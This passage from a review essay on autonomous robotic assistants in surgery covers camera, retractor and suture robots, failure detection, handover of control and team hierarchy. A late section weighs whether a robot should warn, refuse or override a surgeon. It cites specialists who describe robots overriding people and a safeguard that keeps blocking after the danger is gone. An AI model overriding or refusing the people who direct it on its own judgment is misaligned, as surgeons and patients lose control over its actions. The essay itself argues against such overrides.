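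The more weight the designer gives to the starting guess, the more slowly the predictions change. Suppose software for a surgical robot starts by treating "clip" and "keep dissecting" as equally likely, and gives that guess the weight of ten past observations, five for each action. If the surgeon then clips in all eight training runs, the estimate for clipping rises to (5 + 8)/(10 + 8), or 72%. If the guess had the weight of 100 past observations, the same eight runs would raise the estimate only to 58/108, or 54%. Giving the starting guess less weight helps the robot adapt quickly, but also makes it easier for a few unusual operations to skew its predictions.

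Nikolaidis and Shah compared cross-training, in which the person and the robot swap jobs, with a method in which people rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad. In the real task, the person and the robot moved at the same time 71% more after cross-training than after the rating method, and the person spent 41% less time idle. The robot's plan also matched the person's preferences more closely, and people trusted the robot more. Swapping jobs probably helps because people can demonstrate a preferred order more easily than they can convey it through ratings, and because they see the task from the robot's side.

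Surgeons could do similar cross-training in a simulator, moving the retractor themselves while the software played the surgeon's part. But placing three screws allows only a few possible plans, whereas tissue can move in countless ways. All the participants had also described their preferred order in words before training began. For such a simple task, giving the robot that description might have worked just as well as cross-training, but the study did not compare the two.

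Matching a person's preferences carries a risk in surgery that it does not carry in a task with screws. Nikolaidis and Shah cite research in which human teams with similar mental models outperformed teams whose models were more accurate but less similar. A robot that learned only to match its surgeon could learn to help clip the duct before anyone had confirmed the critical view of safety. Training should therefore be able to change how the arm holds the liver, but not which checks must come before a clip. The rest of the team also needs to train with the robot, because a nurse who never has will not know the habits it learned from the surgeon.

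### Software that notices when plans diverge

Team members often discover that they have different plans only when one of them does something unexpected. In *Towards an AI Coach to Infer Team Mental Model Alignment in Healthcare*, Seo, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried to detect such differences earlier in two simulated situations from heart surgery.

One example involved protamine, a drug that restores normal clotting after the patient comes off the heart-lung machine. The anaesthetist should give it gradually, because a full dose at once can cause a life-threatening reaction. A trainee may wrongly expect to give it all at once, as with heparin, the drug it reverses. The surgeon asks for the protamine but cannot see how the trainee gives it, because a sterile drape hangs between them.

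The software uses Bayes' rule to estimate each person's most probable plan from their actions so far, and reports a mismatch if the plans differ. In the simulation, trainees with the correct plan talked to the surgeon more often, so a long silence raised the estimated probability that a trainee had the wrong plan.

Seo and colleagues generated 300 simulated cases, and the trainee had the wrong plan in 155 of them. Just before the trainee gave the drug, the software detected 119 of the 155 (76.8%). Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, or about 199 correct cases, so it must have raised a false alarm in about 65 of the 145 cases in which the plans agreed.

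The researchers consider false alarms less important when lives are at stake. That is reasonable if half of all trainees have the wrong plan, as in the simulation, but such mistakes are presumably much rarer in real surgery. If one trainee in 100 had the wrong plan, 1,000 operations would produce about eight correct warnings and 444 false ones, and the team would soon start ignoring them. Asking every trainee, "How are you going to give it?" would take a few seconds and catch more of the mistakes.

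In the other simulation, a circulating nurse had to fetch either sutures or a scalpel. The software detected 75.9% of misunderstandings within five steps of the request, and 98.5% by the end of the task. It had no access to the scrub nurse's request, so a nurse who repeated the request aloud would have solved the same problem sooner. The software also had an unrealistic advantage in both simulations, because it interpreted people's actions with the same rules that had generated them.

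A later system, *Socratic* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), learned from recordings of people how their intentions lead to actions. Forty participants each worked with a simulated robot on two online tasks, carrying boxes to a truck and rescuing flood victims, and marked where they intended to go. When the software later detected that a person and the robot had incompatible plans, it estimated how much better the team would do with the best common plan. It interrupted only if the expected gain exceeded a penalty for interrupting plus a safety margin. In the box task, the penalty was one time step and the margin five, so the gain had to be more than six steps.

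In a randomised trial with 30 people in each group, those with the coaching software averaged 90.8 points in the box task, compared with 78.6 for those without it. In the flood task, they rescued an average of 6.1 of the seven victims, compared with 5.3. The software interrupted an average of 3.9 times in the box task and 2.3 times in the flood task. Most participants' ratings were favourable, though one complained that a suggestion had come too late and wasted several moves.

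This is better evidence than the earlier simulation, because real people did better with the software. But the trial doesn't show that they improved because their plans matched the robot's. The participants saw only part of the scene and could not talk to the robot about their plans, while the software had a complete view and recommended the best move. That advice alone could explain the improvement. Surgery also differs from the trial, because a surgical team can talk and no software has a complete view of the patient's anatomy or can identify the best plan for it.

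A robot holding a retractor could use the same kind of calculation to compare its own next task with the surgeon's most likely plan. If the two differ, it can keep still and ask, "Hold or release?" rather than recommend an action.

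## How well do robots assist surgeons today?

A robot that follows the surgeon's plan must also do the physical work well enough to be useful. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan and colleagues found 32 experiments published since 2015 in which a robot acted on its own to help a surgeon in keyhole surgery. The robot guided the camera in 69% of them and handled tissue, needles or other objects in 31%.

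None of these experiments involved a living patient or animal. About 62% used phantoms (artificial models of the body), 19% used computer simulation and 19% used excised tissue. The review's criteria covered only these three kinds of test, so it may have missed work on live animals. The surgeon's part was often simple too. In 12 of the 32 studies, it included picking up objects and moving them.

Most of the studies reported shorter tasks or a lower workload, but usually compared the robot with a surgeon working alone. A hospital would also want to know how the robot compares with a human assistant, which at least three of the studies tested. Bauzano and colleagues built a robot that recognised the surgeon's gestures during stitching, and the work took about as long as with a human assistant. Surgeons using a camera robot built by Sandoval and colleagues worked within a smaller range of angles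 and were under less physical strain than with a human assistant. In a study by Liu, Colan and colleagues (2024), a robot was about as good as a person at stretching tissue for the surgeon.

The review identifies four obstacles, and some studies faced more than one:

| Obstacle | Studies | What it could mean in a gallbladder removal |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the surgeon's preferences | 20 | One surgeon wants the camera close to the duct, another wants to see the liver as well |
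| Following the procedure | 14 | The robot treats a pause before clipping as the end of a step |
| Learning to work jointly | 5 | Recordings of a surgeon working alone contain no examples of good assistance |
| Exchanging information | 4 | The robot mishears a command in a noisy room |

These counts partly reflect what researchers chose to build. Preferences come first because most of the robots guided cameras, and surgeons prefer different views. Communication probably comes last because a robot on a laboratory bench usually has only one person to communicate with.

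### Holding the camera

Robotic assistance has advanced furthest in camera control. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (Gao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that guided the camera throughout complete kidney removals in live pigs. Its software recognises the stage of the operation and what each instrument is doing to which tissue. It then estimates where the surgeon's attention is, using patterns the researchers had found with eye tracking. An explicit network of rules determines the camera movement, so engineers can trace each movement to the situation that triggered it.

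The robot gave a steadier view than human assistants did and showed more of what the surgeon needed, though a better view does not necessarily make the operation safer. This test was more demanding than any in the 2025 review because the robot had to assist throughout a whole operation and work with surgeons of differing experience.

The software identified the stage correctly 93.5% of the time, but recognised only 74% of idle periods, which can occur when blood or smoke covers the view. Gao and colleagues consider these mistakes unlikely to matter because the surgeon does nothing critical during a pause. But a surgeon who cannot see needs the camera assistant's help more than usual, at least to clean the lens.

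A simpler design leaves large camera movements to the surgeon. *Autonomous Laparoscope Control through Unified Mechanics-Based Representation of Multimodal Intraoperative Information* (2026) tested this design in a live pig. The robot made small camera movements to follow the surgeon's instruments, and the surgeon used a handle to swing the camera to a new area. The robot did not have to predict where the surgeon wanted to go next, but the surgeon needed a free hand to use the handle.

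Most of the evidence from patients concerns commercial holders that do less by themselves. Azagury and colleagues found the same average operating time with and without one such holder, Maestro. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from their figures, is about four minutes either way, so Maestro could have shortened or lengthened the average operation by a few minutes.

*Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) credits holders such as SoloAssist, FreeHand and Maestro with reducing workload and freeing skilled staff. One of the studies it cites, by Mercoli, Tzedakis and colleagues (2026), examined whether surgeons could operate safely without an assistant. It was an early development study, which refines a new method before anyone tests whether it is better than the old one.

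Gao and colleagues are more critical of commercial camera robots, because surgeons usually have to steer them with foot pedals or head movements while operating. Both views may be right, since a mechanical holder doesn't tire or shake but can leave the surgeon with a job that an assistant used to do.

None of this shows whether a robot that chooses its own view would help in operations on patients. In the closest test so far, a display developed by Gu and colleagues enlarged part of the picture during real operations but did not move the camera.

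### Holding tissue out of the way

Retraction is riskier than camera work because a mistake can move the tissue the surgeon is about to cut. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated one small part of retraction in open surgery. The surgeon places a retractor, pulls the tissue back and holds it there. A robotic arm then grips the exposed part of the retractor's shaft and holds it in place after the surgeon lets go.

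The researchers trained the software on 1,500 simulated examples, without human demonstrations. Two surgeons then each set up 25 retractor positions on a model abdomen, and the robot had one attempt at each position.

| Result | Trials out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Grasped the retractor and preserved the exposure | 39 (78%) |
| Grasped the retractor but lost the exposure | 6 (12%) |
| Missed the retractor or touched something too early | 5 (10%) |

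The robot grasped the retractor in 90% of trials but did what the surgeon wanted in only 78%. If the gripper closes off-centre, one side touches the shaft first and pushes or twists it, which moves the far end of the retractor and the tissue with it. The surgeon can then lose sight of the target even though the robot's sensors register a firm grip.

A bad grasp may be worse than a complete miss, because the surgeon has already let go of the retractor and may have picked up another instrument. After a miss, the surgeon is still holding the retractor and can try again.

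Counting only grasps would also have hidden the value of training the robot on examples of recovering from a poor approach. Without those examples in its training set, the robot still grasped the retractor in 78% of trials but preserved the exposure in only 34%.

Another weakness was less apparent in simulation. The software normally blanks out everything in the picture except the retractor. When Wang and colleagues removed this step, the share of successful grasps fell from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% with the real robot. An operating room's appearance changes from hour to hour, so a robot that depends on a familiar background would be of little use there.

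A successful grasp took about 10 seconds on average, and the surgeon had to keep the retractor still throughout. That wait might be acceptable if the robot then held the retractor for half an hour, but the trials ended at the handover. The arm then stayed where it was, whereas a human assistant would keep adjusting the pull as the tissue came free. The robot also had no system for detecting an imminent collision, and it touched the surgeon's hand in one of the 50 trials.

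The robot did worse with two retractors that were not in the training examples. It preserved the exposure in 64% of trials with the one that had a similar flat shaft, and in 50% with the one that had a round handle.

*Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez et al., 2026) tested a task that needs closer coordination. In keyhole surgery on the bowel, the surgeon points at a segment with an instrument, and the robot grasps that segment. The robot must hold still until the surgeon has gripped the other end, then pull the segment straight and keep it under tension.

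The software contains a small specialised network for each of five phases, and another network that estimates the probability of each phase. The robot's movement is the average of the specialised networks' outputs, weighted by these probabilities. If holding still has a probability of 80% and pulling has 20%, and the pulling network's output is a 5 mm movement, the robot moves 1 mm. The robot may therefore start to move slowly when it is unclear from the estimates whether the surgeon is ready. RoboAssist, by contrast, waits for confirmation before it starts a task that depends on the surgeon.

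The robot succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on a phantom, compared with 10 of 20 for the same basic software without the specialised networks. It also succeeded in 12 of 15 trials on excised pig bowel, without further training. The researchers then tested it in live pigs, but reported only qualitative results.

Two general-purpose robot models failed all 20 of their trials on the phantom. One, π0.5, often started pulling before it had a grip, or acted as though the surgeon had already taken the other end. These errors reflect poor implicit coordination as much as poor dexterity, because the same movements would have been correct a moment later.

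Three people with medical training judged each trial by its final picture, which had to show both instruments gripping the bowel with enough tension between them. A robot that pulled slightly too early but ended in the right position would still pass. The success rate is therefore better evidence that the robot can retract bowel than that it waits for the surgeon.

In both experiments, the surgeon showed the robot what to hold. *Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to let the robot work out for itself how to expose tissue. The software tracks the visible edge of the tissue, adjusts the pull to uncover what lies beneath, and uses estimated force to avoid pulling too hard. The team tested it in simulation and on several materials, including excised tissue.

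The Chinese University of Hong Kong reports that its robotic system retracted tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel in a live animal (CUHK, 2025). The university suggests that such an arm could become a surgeon's "third hand", but its announcement gives no success rates.

### Following a suture

When a surgeon closes a wound with one long thread, an assistant catches the thread after each stitch and keeps it taut. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, tried to teach an inexpensive robotic arm to do this. They trained four kinds of software on 160 recorded demonstrations performed by remote control.

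In the main test, a person held the thread still above a silicone pad, and the robot had to find and grasp it. The researchers then repeated the test without the blue surgical drape around the pad, so the cameras also captured the table and other clutter. Each kind of software had 20 attempts in each setting.

| Software | Success with the drape | Success without the drape | Average time with the drape |
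|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% | 13.8 seconds |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% | 27.8 seconds |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 10.9 seconds |
| π0 | 75% | 50% | 6.6 seconds |

The most common mistake was misjudging depth, so that the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. More demonstrations did not solve this, probably because a thin thread gives the cameras little to measure. Without the drape, Diffusion Policy made no coherent attempt in 90% of its trials. SmolVLA and π0 handled the change better, probably because they had already learned from large collections of other images and robot movements.

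π0 then helped a surgeon who was actually sewing, in five rounds of five stitches. The robot followed 23 of the 25 stitches (92%) correctly. But it completed only three of the five rounds, because it missed the thread on the last stitch of the other two. Both times, the surgeon had to put down an instrument and correct the robot.

With a success rate of 92% per stitch, and assuming each stitch is independent of the others, the robot would complete five stitches without a failure about two times in three, and 20 stitches only about one time in five. A surgeon closing a long wound would therefore have to expect an interruption.

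The robot did better in the live trial with a surgeon than in the main test, partly because the surgeon helped. Wang and colleagues allowed the surgeon to make small adjustments, such as nudging the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as long as they did not disrupt the sewing. People do this for human assistants too, so the live trial is more realistic than the main test. But its result depends on the surgeon as well as the robot, and might be lower with a less patient surgeon.

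Neither test measured whether the robot pulled with the right force, because silicone is too unlike tissue to test this.

The good results for π0 also cast doubt on the conclusion Mazza and colleagues draw from their bowel experiment, that general-purpose models do not suit surgical tasks with few demonstrations. π0 was the best of the four at following sutures, and SimRetract is built on it. Mazza and colleagues gave their general-purpose models only the view from inside the body and filled the input for the arm's position with zeros. SimRetract's software received depth measurements and the arm's actual position, and the suture-following software had two cameras. The poor results for bowel retraction may therefore be due as much to missing information as to the type of model.

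### Humanoid robots at the operating table

A human-shaped robot could in theory take an assistant's place without changes to the room or the instruments. Two studies in 2026 used the Unitree G1, the model RoboAssist uses, in realistic operations. In both studies, people teleoperated the robot, so they handled almost all the difficult parts of assisting.

In Cho and colleagues' experiment, a robot held the camera while a surgeon opened one of a cadaver's sinuses. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) reports two gallbladder removals in live pigs at the University of California San Diego.

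| Job | Sinus operation in a cadaver | Gallbladder removals in pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting tissue | Surgeon, by hand | Surgeon at a console, through the robot |
| Guiding the camera | Operator with a headset, through the robot | Mostly a human assistant |
| Holding tissue back | Not reported | Mostly a human assistant |
| Placing clips | None needed | People, with ordinary keyhole instruments |
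| Anticipating the next step | The robot's operator | The surgeon and the human assistant |

In the sinus operation, the robot kept the picture stable throughout and the surgeon completed the procedure. Even though a human operator did all the interpreting for the robot, the surgeon and operator first had to agree on a common language. Surgeons give directions relative to the patient, and the operator was controlling a robot that faced the patient from its own angle. Practice sessions greatly improved their coordination.

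The surgeon called the robot "better than what I expected, but nowhere near the quality" of a human assistant. It sometimes pressed too hard on the surrounding tissue, which could have harmed a living patient. The operator could not feel the force through the controls. The camera also took up the middle of the narrow passage, whereas a human assistant usually keeps it at the edge to leave room for the surgeon's instruments.

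Better software for predicting the surgeon's next step would not have solved either problem, because a person was already doing that. The robot also needed a sense of touch and a better position for its arm. The evidence is one operation and an interview with one surgeon, but it shows physical problems that experiments on prediction would miss.

In the pig operations, the main humanoid reproduced the console surgeon's hand movements, as da Vinci does, rather than assisting. A second humanoid held the camera and retracted tissue, but only briefly, during the first operation. UC San Diego's *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery* gives a different impression, stating that two humanoids working side by side performed one of the operations. The paper on the operations is the better guide because it describes who did what in much more detail.

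The surgeon spent 56 minutes controlling the robot in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team had to recalibrate or reposition it eight times in the first and four in the second. Both operations succeeded without a switch to another method, though the second involved a small bile leak and some bleeding from the liver. Four members of the surgical team rated the robot's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average. They complained of limited reach and strength, frequent recalibration and overheating.

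In laboratory tests, people who moved rubber rings between pegs had about the same error scores with the humanoid as with a research version of da Vinci. In a harder exercise, 13 surgeons averaged 6.25 errors and took 560 seconds with the humanoid, compared with 1.33 errors and 118 seconds with da Vinci Xi, a commercial model. These results only partly support the description, by a participating surgeon in the university's announcement, of the humanoid as just as precise as an existing surgical robot.

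UC San Diego says one of the team's goals is an autonomous surgical assistant. The two studies are useful for that goal because they test the robot's body separately from the software, but they are not evidence that a humanoid can work out what a surgeon needs.

### Why operating alone is a different skill

The most impressive autonomous surgery was done by a robot that was not assisting anyone. In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot performed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on eight excised pig gallbladders that were not used in its training. It succeeded on all eight, but a sample this small is compatible with a true success rate as low as 63%.

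The stage consists of 17 tasks, such as gripping a duct, placing a clip and cutting between clips. One part of the software uses the camera images to produce an instruction in words, and another turns the instruction into movement. If something goes wrong, the first part can issue a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". According to the *SRT-H* project page, the researchers taught this by deliberately putting the robot in bad positions and demonstrating how to recover. In one recording, the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once, and the software corrects it so that it clips only one.

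The robot learned from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training* reports that it was slower than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results. The researchers state that it worked without human intervention, while the newsletter article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions "only routine help from humans". Both descriptions can be true if the people in the room did routine work but did not correct the robot.

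SRT-H's success is weak evidence of how well it would assist a surgeon. Its task demands more precision than holding a retractor, and a clip on the wrong tube could seriously injure a patient, but assisting is difficult for other reasons.

The first is timing. A robot working alone can start each task when it finishes the last, but the bowel-retraction robot has to wait for the surgeon to grip the other end. SRT-H could retry a missed grasp because nobody was waiting and the tissue stayed where it was, but if a retractor slips while the surgeon is cutting beneath it, a second attempt may come too late.

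Success is also harder to define. Two experts can agree on whether the clips on a duct are in the right place, but whether the liver is held high enough depends on what the surgeon wants to do next. This is one reason so many of the studies in the 2025 review had trouble with surgeons' preferences.

Training data for assistance are also harder to collect. One person controlling the robot can provide a demonstration for SRT-H, but demonstrating assistance takes two people responding to each other. Colan and colleagues note that no simulation covers the full range of what a human partner might do. SimRetract simulated the surgeon as a hand that held the retractor and gave way slightly when pushed.

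A robotic assistant has one advantage over a robot working alone, because the surgeon can make up for its small mistakes. The surgeon who nudged the thread towards the gripper, for example, did so without being asked.

Robots that perform steps alone have also begun to operate on living organs, not just excised ones. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that learned from surgeons' demonstrations with handheld instruments and then carried out appendix surgery in live animals. Giving the software earlier practice on excised tissue did not change any of its decisions in the live animals. If the same is true of other operations, SRT-H's results on excised gallbladders may be a poor guide to how it would perform in a living body, where there is breathing and bleeding.

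Part of SRT-H's design could still be useful in an assistant. Its instructions are in ordinary words, and its developers want people to be able to correct it by speaking. A retractor robot built the same way could display "lift the liver higher" before moving, giving the surgeon a chance to say no.

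## What should happen when the robot is wrong, unsure or failing?

Suppose a robotic arm is holding the liver up while the surgeon separates the gallbladder from it with an electric hook. Smoke covers the camera lens, and when it clears, the robot's software can no longer find the edge of the liver. The arm is still holding the liver, its force sensor still works and the surgeon is still cutting. The robot could freeze, let go, withdraw its instrument or ask for help.

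The arm should freeze and ask for help, staying still until help arrives. Letting go is the most dangerous choice because the liver could fall onto the hot hook. Withdrawing is also dangerous because the arm would first have to tear the tissue or open its jaws.

Freezing an arm that is holding the liver can increase how hard it pulls, because the liver moves with every breath. Suppose the arm pulls with 3 newtons, the liver moves 10 mm away from it, and each millimetre of stretch adds 0.2 newtons (all invented numbers). An arm locked in position would then pull with 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 newtons. An arm that kept its force constant would move with the liver, but if the tissue started to tear, the resistance would drop and the arm would pull further, making the tear worse. A reasonable compromise is to hold the position and give way only above a set force.

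The same response would be wrong for other tasks:

| What the arm is doing | Sensible first response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the liver during a cut | Hold still, limit the force, ask for help | Any sudden movement puts tissue in the way of the hook |
| Pressing on a bleeding vessel | Keep pressing until someone else controls the bleeding | Letting go restarts the bleeding |
| Carrying a tool through empty space | Stop, then back away when the path is clear | The arm is supporting nothing |
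| Cutting with heat | Stop moving and switch off the heat | A hot tip that stays still keeps burning |
| Gripping tissue when the patient's heart stops | Let go on the surgeon's order and clear the way | The team needs to reach the chest |

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes a kidney-surgery robot with separate controls for movement and heat. An assistant can block outside commands, which stops the arms that hold the tools, and can unplug the electric cutting tool. The robot moves at no more than 2 mm per second inside tissue, compared with 60 mm per second in free space. If a supervisor takes one second to stop it, the tool travels at most 2 mm through the kidney.

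In the liver example, the surgeon controls the hook. Switching it off automatically would help if the surgeon were dissecting, but could do harm if they were sealing a bleeding vessel. The robot should leave the hook alone and alert the surgeon.

Experts on surgeon-controlled robots support the rule about bleeding. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) presents rules for detaching a robot from a patient in an emergency, which 52 people from ten countries, mostly surgeons and first assistants, helped to develop. All 40 who voted on the question agreed that an arm controlling bleeding should stay in place until the team has another way to control it. But if nobody can control the bleeding, or the patient's heart or breathing is failing, they wanted the instruments out immediately. These are expert opinions, and nobody has yet tested the full set of rules.

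### Can a robot tell when it needs help?

*Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that asks for help when its software is unsure how to move a piece of tissue. The researchers trained five versions of the same neural network and measured how much their proposed movements differed. The amount of disagreement predicted failure poorly. The change in disagreement after the first movement was more useful, because disagreement tended to fall further in successful attempts. The robot therefore asked for help if the drop was too small.

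The researchers tested this on chicken and beef tissue. Without help, the robot would have failed in 21 of 40 trials.

| What triggers a request | Failures the software missed | Unnecessary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about position | 2 of 21 | 4 of 19 |
| Disagreement about position or rotation | 1 of 21 | 9 of 19 |

With the position rule, the failure rate fell from 52.5% to 5%, but only because a person finished the task in 23 of the 40 trials. The paper's figure of about 79% autonomous operation covers only the 19 trials in which the robot could have succeeded alone. Across all 40 trials, the robot worked alone in 17, and in two of those it failed without asking for help.

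Unnecessary requests can also cause harm by distracting the surgeon. Thompson and colleagues add the number of missed failures to the number of unnecessary requests multiplied by q, the chance that such a request causes a failure elsewhere. The totals for the two rules are 2 + 4q and 1 + 9q, which are equal when q is 20%. Below that, the more cautious rule (1 + 9q) is better. There were too few trials for the exact threshold to mean much, but the calculation shows that the best setting depends on what else the surgeon is doing.

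The setting may also need to change with the task. In ten trials with two arms, the position rule produced seven requests, although only one was necessary.

*Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) uses a similar method to return control to the surgeon in unfamiliar situations, whereas most earlier designs switched control only according to the stage of the task. But neither system can reliably detect a mistake that all its networks have learned, because the networks will agree on the wrong movement, so a person still has to notice those mistakes.

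### How should control change hands?

An alarm tells people that something is wrong, but it does not settle who will hold the liver. A safe transfer of control needs several steps:

| Step | In the liver example |
|---|---|
| Keep the task stable | The arm holds still and limits its force |
| Explain the problem | The robot announces, "Liver edge lost. Still holding. Assistant needed." |
| Agree who takes over | The first assistant answers, "I'm taking the liver" |
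| Take the load | The assistant grips the liver while the surgeon keeps the hook clear |
| Release | The arm lets go after the assistant confirms a secure grip and the surgeon agrees |
| Prevent a surprise restart | The arm stays still until someone deliberately restarts it |

The assistant needs to know what the arm is holding, how hard it is pulling, why it stopped, how long it can keep holding and what the surgeon is doing underneath. The reason for the stop determines which information the assistant can trust. The force reading may still be right if the software has lost the image, but it could be dangerously misleading if the force sensor has failed.

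Other fields already have rules for some of these steps. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers in areas such as aviation, space and industry. Some require the robot to announce a change of mode, show whether a person or the machine should do a task, or stay in a safe state if the transfer fails. Another lets the robot resume after a failure only when someone outside the shared workspace restarts it. RoboAssist's emergency stop similarly lasts until someone outside the system ends it.

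Only five of the 361 requirements concern giving the robot information about the person, compared with 35 about showing the robot's status to people. A retractor arm needs to show its status and receive information about the team, because a first assistant who is already using both hands to control bleeding can't take over holding the liver when the arm requests it.

The best evidence on how long people need to take over from automation comes from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an analysis in which drivers took 2.72 seconds on average to take over from an automated car. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some drivers needed far longer than the average. Too little warning led to poor driving, while very early warnings could seem like false alarms.

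These times run only until the driver first steers or brakes on purpose, which can happen before the driver fully understands the situation. A first assistant may also have to put down one instrument and pick up another before taking over. Unlike a car on a motorway, though, a retractor arm can often hold still for a minute, so designers should let it hold until someone confirms the transfer rather than set a countdown.

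### Why people may not step in

A robot that rarely fails is hard to supervise. Suppose the arm makes a serious mistake once in every 500 uses, and an assistant watches it four times a day. The assistant would see a mistake about once every 125 working days, and after months without one, it would be natural to start looking elsewhere.

Some researchers have tried to make the robot respond to lapses in the user's attention. In *Visual Attention Based Cognitive Human-Robot Collaboration for Pedicle Screw Placement* (2024), participants drilled into artificial bone while a screen distracted them with arithmetic problems for 20 seconds. One of the three settings adjusted the robot's share of control according to the person's visual attention. Such a system could wrongly detect a lapse when a surgeon looks away for a good reason, such as to check the patient's blood pressure.

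People may also see a problem and not act, though the evidence here comes from conversation robots rather than surgery. In pilot experiments for *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (2024), remote operators listened to a robot talking with a person and could take over whenever the conversation broke down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. The researchers suspected that the operators were reluctant to interrupt, and later added an on-screen prompt. A surgical assistant might hesitate for the same reason.

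Trust in a system that is usually right makes this worse. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* cites research from outside surgery in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone, especially on decision tasks. Adding a human supervisor therefore doesn't guarantee better safety than the machine alone.

A person supervising the robot also has to be able to do its job. If the robot does all the routine retraction and stops only when the tissue is unusual, the assistant has to take over the difficult cases with little practice. Hospitals may therefore need to have people do some of the routine retraction, especially since trainees like those Beane studied already get less practice because of surgeon-controlled robots.

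Emergency undocking is an extreme example of a rarely used skill. *Emergency Undocking Curriculum in Robotic Surgery* notes that a doctor may never need it and may get little or no training in it. Nobody knows how often it happens, but Ryan and colleagues plan for rates between 0.1% and 1%. A surgeon who does 100 robotic operations a year would then face it once every one to ten years.

Simulation can provide some of the missing practice. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams started chest compressions after an average of 58 seconds in the first round and 32 seconds in the third. Mahendran and colleagues describe a study in which 20 simulations cut the time needed to switch from robotic to open prostate surgery by 55%. Many of the errors came from people doing tasks in the wrong order or getting in each other's way. These studies are evidence that practice helps,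 but not direct evidence of how fast skills fade.

### How rank keeps people quiet

A nurse who suspects that the robot is pulling too hard may hesitate to say so. Speaking up could immediately annoy the surgeon or reveal a misunderstanding, while staying silent usually has no visible consequence because most suspected problems turn out to be harmless. The surgeon's seniority adds to the pressure to stay silent, especially for trainees whose careers depend on the surgeon's opinion. *Evolving surgical teams* warns that surgeons who see themselves as the only decision-makers may ignore colleagues' concerns, with catastrophic results.

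Team training based on aviation methods tries to make challenging a colleague routine. It often teaches people to state the concern, repeat it if nobody responds, then call it a safety problem and ask the team to stop. A nurse might say, "The liver is tearing at the edge," and then, "This isn't safe. Please stop." The fixed wording helps because a junior person doesn't have to invent a polite way to contradict a senior one, and the surgeon learns to recognise the words as standard practice rather than a personal attack.

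This is probably more likely to make staff willing to speak up than to improve results for patients. Staff in the Swiss study of briefings during surgery felt more willing to speak up, but the randomised trial of aviation-style training did not establish a benefit for patients. Training also cannot do much if the surgeon punishes the first person who uses it.

Emergency rules can reinforce rank too. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, 41 of 42 respondents agreed that the bedside team should not start removing instruments without the console surgeon's explicit instruction. This rule prevents someone from pulling out the instrument that is controlling the bleeding, but it leaves the team without an instruction to act on if the surgeon has not recognised the emergency. The rules also require circulating staff to move the robot, yet no one on the panel worked primarily as a scrub or circulating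 nurse.

*Standardising robotic system setup* and *Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool* both report that experts did not agree on assigning emergency roles in every briefing, possibly because such emergencies are rare. Their rarity is a better reason to assign the roles than to skip them, since a team is unlikely to remember roles it has never used. Planning for a robotic assistant's failure might take one sentence in the briefing, such as "If the arm stops, Maria takes the liver."

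*Evolving surgical teams* suggests limiting voice commands to authorised users, which makes sense for moving or releasing an arm. But anyone in the room should be able to make a retractor arm hold still. An unnecessary pause usually delays the operation by a few seconds, but a nurse who has to persuade the surgeon first may be too late to stop the arm.

### Should a robot warn, refuse or obey?

Suppose the surgeon tells the arm to release the liver, but the software detects what looks like a half-closed clip on the artery. If the robot obeys, it defers to the surgeon, who knows the plan and can see more of the situation. *Evolving surgical teams* argues that AI trained on past data will struggle in emergencies and unusual cases, which is a good reason for the robot to obey. But surgeons make mistakes, and a robot that always obeys would help a surgeon cut the wrong duct.

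A warning gives the surgeon a chance to reconsider without taking the decision away. It works best when it is specific, such as "Clip may be open. Release anyway?" But frequent false warnings interrupt the work and teach people to answer "yes" without checking.

A refusal works even when the surgeon is distracted. Some surgical robots already will not drive their base away while an arm is attached to a port in the patient, because someone in a hurry could otherwise drag the port through the abdominal wall. But *Standardising robotic system setup* points out that the base may stay locked after the port has come out of the patient if the port is still attached to the arm. In an emergency, the safeguard then delays the team although the danger it was meant to prevent has passed.

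The five specialists whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed described situations in which a robot must guide people or even temporarily override them, for example when someone makes an error or time is short. Overriding a surgeon is hard to justify at present, because software performs worst in rare events and a wrong override could cause an injury that the surgeon is trying to prevent.

Refusal is easiest to defend when the robot measures the danger directly, the patient is safe while it refuses, and a person can deliberately override it. A limit on pulling force usually meets these conditions. The half-closed clip does not meet the first, because the software is interpreting an image, so the robot should warn the surgeon once and then obey. The robot should obey a command to stop moving without question.

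### What has gone wrong so far?

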